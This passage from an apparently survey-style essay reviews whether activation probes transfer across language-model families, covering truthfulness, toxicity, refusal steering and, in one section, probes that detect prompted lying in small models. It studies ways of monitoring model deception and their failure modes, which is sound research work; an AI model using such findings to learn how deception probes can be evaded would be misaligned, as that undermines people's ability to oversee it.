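On trivia, the frozen probes kept at least 94% of the refitted probes' above-chance AUROC in all three families. The safety results varied much more. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these newer models rarely gave unsafe responses. With 200 test prompts, OLMo produced about two unsafe responses per run and GPT-OSS about three. One OLMo run produced none, which left its AUROC undefined. Toxic-chat is the better test because it had about 20 unsafe responses per run, though Gemma's score there still varied widely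 between runs.

GPT-OSS was the only model from an unrelated family tested on mathematics. The frozen probe failed on it, although a refitted one worked. Trivia probes worked well on the same model, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another.

### Why weak models make poor targets

Probes for the correct answer to trivia questions transferred badly to models that often answered wrongly. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the target model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the average AUROC of probes from other models. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B answered 56% of the two-option questions in TruthfulQA correctly, and other models' probes had an average AUROC of 0.46 on it, although its own probe worked well.

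Bakker and Louizos found the same pattern when they tested Llama models of different sizes on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The rows show where the probe came from, and the columns show where they tested it.

| Source | 1B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 8B | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 70B | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The 1B model's probe did much better on the 70B model than on the 1B model. The researchers suggest that larger models keep the features the small model uses, while probes from larger models may depend on distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently.

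A simpler explanation may be that the probe mostly detects which option the model is about to choose, a signal that transfers almost perfectly. Such a probe would appear to detect the truth on a model that is usually right, but would look useless on one that is right about half the time. This would explain why the 1B probe improved on a better model. It would also fit the finding that shorter prompts lowered AUROC by 0.08 for refitted anchored probes but by only 0.01 for transferred ones. The refitted probes may also use information that depends more on the wording.

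Scoring the frozen probes only on two-option questions that the target model gets wrong would show whether they track the truth or the model's choice. The model always chooses the wrong option on those questions, so a probe that tracks its choice would have an AUROC close to zero, while one that tracks the truth would stay above 0.5. Until someone runs this test, the scores of 0.90 to 0.94 on outside families are better evidence that models prepare their answers in similar ways than that they represent truth in similar ways.

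### Five families in shared coordinates

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tested a wider range of properties on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B. The ten properties included harmful requests, sentiment and sycophancy. They used one layer per model and 300 anchors from standard benchmarks. They subtracted the average anchor activation first, so shifting all of a model's activations by the same vector also leaves their coordinates unchanged. For each property, they trained a probe on four models and ran it unchanged on the fifth.

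Averaged over the ten properties, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.96 on four of the models and 0.74 on Gemma. The paper's headline figure of 0.95 excludes Gemma, and the average over all five is 0.90. Kim and Han grouped the other four after measuring the similarity of the models' directions. Directions for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 within the group, compared with 0.19 between Gemma and the group. For factual questions and science, the cosine between Gemma and the group was slightly negative. Because the researchers chose the group after seeing the results, 0.90 is the fairer estimate for a new family, but reporting that the probes failed on one of the five models summarizes the results better than either average.

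They also used labelled examples from each target model to choose its layer. They calculated the model's directions from those examples and picked the layer where the directions best matched the other families'. This probably inflated the cosines. It had little effect on detection, since reading every model at five-eighths of its depth gave an average AUROC of 0.91, and any fixed depth from halfway to seven-eighths gave at least 0.89.

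The choice of datasets is a bigger problem. For toxicity, the positive examples were online comments and the negatives were news articles. For mathematics, the positives were word problems and the negatives came from a different benchmark with the mathematics removed. A classifier could separate such texts by style alone. For the group of four models, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the four properties with positives and negatives from different sources and 0.92 on the other six, with emotion lowest at 0.77.

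### Deception probes on three small models

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, applied the same approach to lying, with 48 anchors and three models: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. Each model answered questions on 24 facts, once honestly and once under a role-play instruction to give a false answer. Nyoma trained a probe on one model's answers and tested it on the others. Across the six transfers, AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.93.

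Role-play prompts contain an instruction that the honest prompts lack, so a probe that detects the instruction would also score well. Nyoma therefore added a second way to elicit lies, a bluffing game, and tested each probe on the format it hadn't seen. With both the format and the model family changed, the average AUROC was 0.82. This result makes it less likely that the probe depends on one template, although both formats include an instruction to mislead.

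The lying prompts were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match, the AUROC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfers involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, it fell from 0.96 to almost zero. The filler had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3's activations and may have caused the reversal, but Nyoma leaves the question open. After this control, the evidence for transfer between families comes from one pair of small models.

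Nyoma also standardised each model's coordinates using that model's own means and standard deviations, which can leak label information if the batch is balanced between honest and deceptive answers.

The four studies froze different things, and none reports preregistering its test of transfer between models.

| Study | What stayed fixed | What the target supplied | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
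| McCann | The autoencoder | Activations for fitting a rotation | Thresholds for an earlier test; the rotation account followed its failure |
| Bakker and Louizos | Probe weights and scaling | Activations on the anchors | Probes and source choices, before the outside models |
| Kim and Han | Probe weights | Activations on the anchors, and labelled examples for choosing a layer | No preregistration reported |
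| Nyoma | Probe weights | Activations on the anchors, and scaling statistics | No preregistration reported |

### Do models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a common arrangement of concepts as they become more capable. If two models place the same examples close together and the same examples far apart, a probe that uses angles to anchors should work on both. Bakker and Louizos see their transfers as evidence that separately trained models organise some information in compatible ways.

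They also tested the shared arrangement more directly. They gave a matching program only the angles among 600 anchors in each of two models, without saying which anchor was which. The program identified 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. It matched more anchors between models of the same family than between families, with 46.8% versus 5.3% on Toxic-chat and 20.6% versus 10.3% on BeaverTails. Unrelated models therefore share far more structure than chance would produce, but much less than models of the same family do.

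The models may share structure only because they process the same text, a problem that Garg's text-only floor addresses for ordinary probes. For anchored probes, a good control would be to use a simple text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a vector, as another source model. If its probes transferred just as well, the result would show only that language models detect similar texts.

Some evidence suggests that the probes detect more than features of the text. Probes for the model's own choice of answer, which isn't written in the question, transferred almost perfectly, even on TruthfulQA, where the models were often wrong. This agreement may be limited, since any model about to write "A" has to prepare for that token. Kim and Han also averaged the refusal directions of the other four families, translated the result into Mistral's coordinates and added it to Mistral's activations.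 Across the range of strengths they tested, the share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 64% to 86%. Mistral's own direction raised it from 58% to 89%, and a random direction had almost no effect. A direction that matched only the style of the texts would be less likely to change the model's behavior.

The claim that convergence grows with capability has weaker support. Shi and colleagues found that, in two model families but not in Pythia, correcting for chance removed most or all of the increase in similarity as models got larger. The strong transfer into larger Llama models may also reflect their higher accuracy.

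On the safety tasks, Bakker and Louizos found no clear evidence that probes transfer better between models with more similar geometry, as would be expected if a common geometry explained transfer. Agreement between two models' anchor angles had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the AUROC of the transferred probes, and the confidence interval included zero. Transfer may depend on a few task-relevant directions, which a measure of overall similarity can easily miss. For now, comparing unlabelled activations isn't a reliable way to predict whether a probe will work on a new family.

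## What a passed or failed test allows one to conclude

A frozen probe can fail on a new model because the model lacks the property, because it holds the property in a form the probe can't read, or because something in the set-up is broken. A success can mislead too, if the probe has only picked up the wording of the prompts. Three more measurements on the new model help to tell these explanations apart:

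- a refitted probe, trained on the new model's own labelled activations;
- a positive control, in which the same method has to detect something the model certainly represents;
- a text-only classifier, which sees the words of the test examples but no activations.

In the table, a probe passes if it clears a threshold that the researchers fixed beforehand.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Positive control | Text-only classifier | Conclusion |
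|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Clearly worse | The same probe can read the property in both models, and simple features of the wording don't explain it |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | As good | The probe may be reading the words |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Clearly worse | The property is readable in the new model, but the two models don't share the code the frozen probe relies on |
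| Fails | Fails | Passes | Either | Limited evidence against a readable signal at that layer and token |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Either | None, because the method may not work at all |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | Either | The refitted probe probably had too few labels |

When a refitted probe works but the frozen one doesn't, as with mathematics on GPT-OSS 20B, the models may represent the property differently, but the alignment, layer or formatting could also be the cause. In one test in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, frozen probes on networks with random weights were 21–29% accurate on new text with numbered sentences. Removing the numbers, which also shifted token positions, reduced accuracy to 11–12%.

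### When a text classifier does as well

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it predicts better than both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier trained on the prompt's words. Such a classifier is usually a logistic regression fitted to counts of words or short runs of letters, with rarer ones given more weight.

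Any probe looks good when compared with a weak text classifier. Tsatsos therefore tried four versions (single words, words and word pairs, runs of three to five characters, and prompt length alone) and compared the probes with the best of them. The number of training labels also matters. Lee and Kondor report that a text classifier for toxicity reached an AUROC of 0.904 when trained on about 5,000 labels, but only 0.836 with 500. A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 would beat the classifier trained on 500 labels but not the one trained on 5,000.

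The advantage of probes over text classifiers varies widely. Lee and Kondor's transferred sentiment probe scored 0.97, against 0.83 for the text classifier, perhaps because a classifier based on word counts misreads phrases like "not bad". In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for flattering or overly agreeable responses beat the text classifier by 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model and 0.01 to 0.03 on a Gemma model. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a published criticism that simple text classifiers match probes for malicious prompts. Its own probes had a different task, finding unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. They caught 29% to 81% of these items, at least 21 percentage points more than the text classifier in every comparison.

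The result can also depend on when the probe reads the activations. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's decision to intervene were only modestly better than a text classifier before the model reasoned, but substantially better afterwards. But the text classifier saw only the prompt, so a classifier that also saw the written reasoning would be a fairer comparison for the later probes.

A tie between a probe and a text classifier doesn't prove that the probe relies on words, because the two can reach the same score by getting different examples right. Testing on texts without the telltale words is more informative. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested emotion probes this way in six model variants. Transfer from texts full of emotion words to clinical descriptions without them was worse than transfer in the other direction. Testing on a different dataset can also reveal a text classifier's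 weakness. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier trained on artificial conversations did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

### A failed test and its follow-ups

*Before the Choice* shows that interpreting a failed test can take a lot of work. The study used a single model, so it tested its frozen probe on new scenarios rather than on a new model, but the same reasoning applies.

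Sion Israel Sion tested whether Gemma 4 31B represents the path it is about to reject. Each scenario listed rules for moving between states, two possible first actions and the rewards at the end, and the model had to reply with the better action. Just before the reply, the probe had to pick the second state on the rejected path from six candidates. Scenarios came in related pairs, and a pair counted only if the probe got both right, so guessing would succeed on 1 in 36 pairs, or 2.8%.

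On development data, the best probe got 3.0% of pairs right, compared with 15.6% for a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's chosen action. The plan didn't allow changes in response to this result, so Sion ran the chosen probe once on the sealed test. The probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs right, and the baseline got 19.5%.

All of Sion's follow-up work was exploratory. The sealed test had already been used, so Sion started with the existing development data and tried many configurations on it, knowing that the original probe had failed.

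The original probe was faulty. It couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly, although simple linear probes could read the model's choice with 97–100% accuracy. The original probe represented each candidate state by fixed vectors for the tokens in the state's label, and those vectors contain no information about the state's place in the scenario. A positive control based on the model's choice would have passed without exposing this fault, so a control needs to use the same kind of probe on a similar task.

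Sion then represented each candidate by the model's activation at the point where it read the label. Paired accuracy rose to about 69%, but the probe could have reached the answer by elimination. Only two states were at the second step, one on each path, so identifying the one on the chosen path also identified the other. A control that worked this way got 82% of pairs right. Sion had already planned a new confirmatory test but abandoned it, because more scenarios would not have separated the two explanations.

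### A better test of the rejected path

The redesigned scenarios gave the rejected path two branches of equal length. In one scenario, state K led to a reward and state M to a dead end, and its partner swapped the two. Both scenarios had the same best action and the same candidates, and each label appeared the same number of times in both.

In one version, the labels K and M came before the rules that differed, so their activations were bit-for-bit identical in both scenarios. A probe that used only those activations and the model's choice would have to give the same answer both times and would be right exactly once. Any accuracy above 50% would have to involve the activation just before the reply, although even that wouldn't show that the model had imagined the rejected path step by step.

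Sion originally planned to count pairs in which both answers were right and to compare the result with 25%, the chance of winning two coin tosses. But a probe's two answers may not be independent, as three probes with no useful information illustrate:

| Behaviour of the probe | Pairs with both right | Individual answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer in both scenarios | 0% | 50% |
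| Guesses independently each time | 25% | 50% |
| Gives opposite answers in the two scenarios | 50% | 50% |

A probe could give opposite answers because of an irrelevant difference between the prompts. When Sion simulated this, the probe passed under the original rule every time. Before collecting the new activations, Sion switched to a rule that counted individual answers and compared them with 50%. The significance test treated each family of related scenarios as one observation. In simulations, the new rule produced false positives 2.2% to 2.5% of the time, in line with its 2.5% threshold.

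The positive control was to identify the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates. Accuracy in the first run was 39.9%, below the required 80%, so Sion counted the probe's failure on the rejected path as inconclusive. Sion then added scenarios and chose a new layer using only the positive control. On scenarios not used for training or selection, accuracy on the control was 88.6%, and the probe identified with 75.6% accuracy which branch of the chosen path continued.

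For the rejected path, accuracy was 52.1% (p = 0.18, 95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%). The method detected similar information for the chosen path, so an equally strong signal for the rejected path would probably have shown up. The test could have missed a weaker signal, a signal at another layer, or one that needs a different probe.

One can't conclude that the model holds no information about the rejected path, because accuracy on that path rose to 70.3% when the rules that differed came before the labels. Sion didn't run another sealed test because even 600 new scenario families would have given it only about a 35% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point advantage.

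### Predicting that a probe will find nothing

In May 2026, another researcher tested the idea that a transformer represents a property only if it needs that property to predict the next token. The researcher committed predictions to a public git repository before training small transformers on two kinds of data. One prediction was that, for a property the model didn't need, a probe on the trained model would score at most 0.10 higher than a probe on an untrained one.

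One model learned to continue paths through mazes. The next step depends only on the current cell and the goal, so the probe should not have been able to read the starting cell late in the path. But it scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one.

The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow for attention copying early tokens forward, whether or not the model needs them. Even then, a model trained on web-server logs should not have kept a running count of large responses, since no single token contains that count, but the gap was 0.29. Part of this could have come from the model tracking its position in the log, because the count rises as the log goes on. After correcting for position, the gap was still 0.22.

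The results suggest that a trained model can hold readable information that its task doesn't require. The model may still have used that information, since it was the researcher who judged that the task didn't require it.

### Tests sealed by software

*Readable Is Not Steerable*, the fluid-flow paper that labels its claims confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc, also used software to control access to its test data. For two of its three studies, Manvendra Modgil wrote a data loader that opened the test set only if the request came from the frozen evaluation script and the preregistration was already committed and unchanged. Modgil also committed a hash of every network before scoring it, so that nobody could later substitute a better one. The first study's test set had no such lock, only a rule that it could be opened once.

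A researcher who writes the lock can also remove it. It guards against accidents and second thoughts more than against fraud.

| Study | Prediction | Result | Registered verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network that learns to predict the flow will organise its activations around physical quantities better than an untrained one | Failed all three criteria | Not supported |
| 2 | Networks that draw the flow will make its swirling strength prominent in their activations, and a common training penalty will reduce this | The first part held; the second passed for one of two kinds of network | Partially supported |
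| 3 | A new design will provide one direction that controls the flow's overall strength and another that controls its pattern | Both directions worked in three of five networks; the plan required four | Partially supported |

The second study shows why testing on new data may not be enough. To pass, the penalty had to reduce prominence by at least 0.20. In the kind of network that failed, the reduction was 0.149 in newly trained copies. On the same sealed data, it would have been 0.262 in the copies from the exploratory work, so testing only those copies would have produced a pass.

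In the third study, Modgil later noticed that a second rule for finding the pattern direction had also worked in three of the five networks. At least one of the two rules worked in each of the five. Modgil labels this result post hoc and leaves the verdict unchanged, because accepting either rule gives every network two chances to pass.

The finding in the paper's title is labeled only as exploratory. A direction fitted to predict the pattern of the flow was almost perfectly accurate, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but pushing the network's activations along it barely changed the flow the network produced. The pattern could be predicted nearly as well from an untrained network, with a correlation of 0.96. A probe for this property could therefore pass on one network after another without showing that any of them had learned or used the property.

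### Readable in many models, used by how many?

Only an intervention on the activations can establish that a model uses a property. A property that a probe can read may not respond to such an intervention, as the failure to steer Phi-4's plus and minus signs showed. One reason, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), is that many probes can be equally accurate while pointing in different directions, and their accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses, if any.

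*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that mattered most to a probe and those that mattered most to the model's output. Removing features that mattered to both changed the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

A failed intervention can also be the probe's fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. If the activations' main directions of variation serve as axes, the probe's weight on each one is

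weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the property, while another has a variance of 0.01 and an accidental covariance of 0.01. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.05 and 1, so the accidental direction gets 20 times the weight of the other. With λ/n = 1, the first weight hardly changes and the second falls to about 0.01.

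On Llama 2 7B, Emneby and colleagues swapped activations between people along the probe's direction, which should have moved the model's answer towards the other person's decade of birth. Swapping with the unpenalised probe left the error the same as with no swap, while swapping with a penalised probe roughly halved it. The team chose the penalty by how well the swaps worked, but fitted each candidate probe only to predict birth years.

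Testing on held-out data would have revealed the unpenalised probe's failure on Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. It would not have revealed the failure on a small transformer that tracked a hidden state, because there the unpenalised probe predicted new examples very well but had almost no effect on the output. The theory doesn't cover the logistic regression behind most probes, and the experiments included only one language model. Still, if a frozen probe fails to steer, it is worth trying a penalised version before concluding that the model doesn't use the property.

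### Moving a computation to another prompt

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied four tests to attention heads in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts asked for simple calculations, comparisons and facts about digits, dates and times. Quirke checked whether removing a head damaged the answers, whether a probe could read the task from it, whether restoring its activation repaired the damage, and whether moving that activation into another prompt transferred the computation.

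Five heads in Qwen seemed to help add and subtract clock times. Removing them cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 6.5. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The probability of the addition prompt's answer more than tripled, but in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the probability of the first prompt's answer rose nearly fourfold. The head had therefore carried over general context from the first prompt rather than the instruction to add.

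Quirke ran the full set of controls on about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer. The heads were readable in all three models, and removing them often did specific damage, so the models were using them for something. The tests did not show that any head carried an operation that would work in another prompt.

These results also do not show that no such state exists, because the positive controls only partly passed. A direction already known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode an explicit instruction to do something else. An override did work in a small transformer trained for the purpose, where it raised success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random direction. But only one of three training runs produced a model with a strong enough signal to test.

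### Six families that could be read but did not answer

Laubrock's study of whether a person or an AI wrote a text is the most direct test of whether many models use a property that probes can detect in many models. Newly fitted probes worked in all six families, before and after post-training. The median results correspond to AUROCs of about 0.83 for short chat messages and 0.97 for newspaper articles. Simple word counts did at least as well (about 0.89 and 0.99), so the probes may have been detecting ordinary differences in style.

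Laubrock also asked the models directly who had written each text, and scored how strongly they preferred "AI" to "human" as the answer. Many scores were close to chance and some were well below it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had an AUROC of about 0.24 on the newspaper articles, so it tended to prefer "AI" more strongly for the human texts. The information was readable in every family, but the models generally failed to use it in their answers. They could still have used it for something else, such as matching the style of a text.

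A second task shows that a model's use of information can change even when probes can read that information equally well. Probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. But several base models answered poorly, and post-training largely corrected this. A probe could pass its test on both the base and post-trained versions without revealing this change.

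Evidence of shared use has to come from interventions on each model. Kim and Han came closest when they made Mistral's responses safer with a refusal direction averaged from four other families, but that covers only one target model. If researchers repeated the test with each of the five families as the target, and fixed the expected direction of the effect beforehand, five successes would pass a one-sided sign test.
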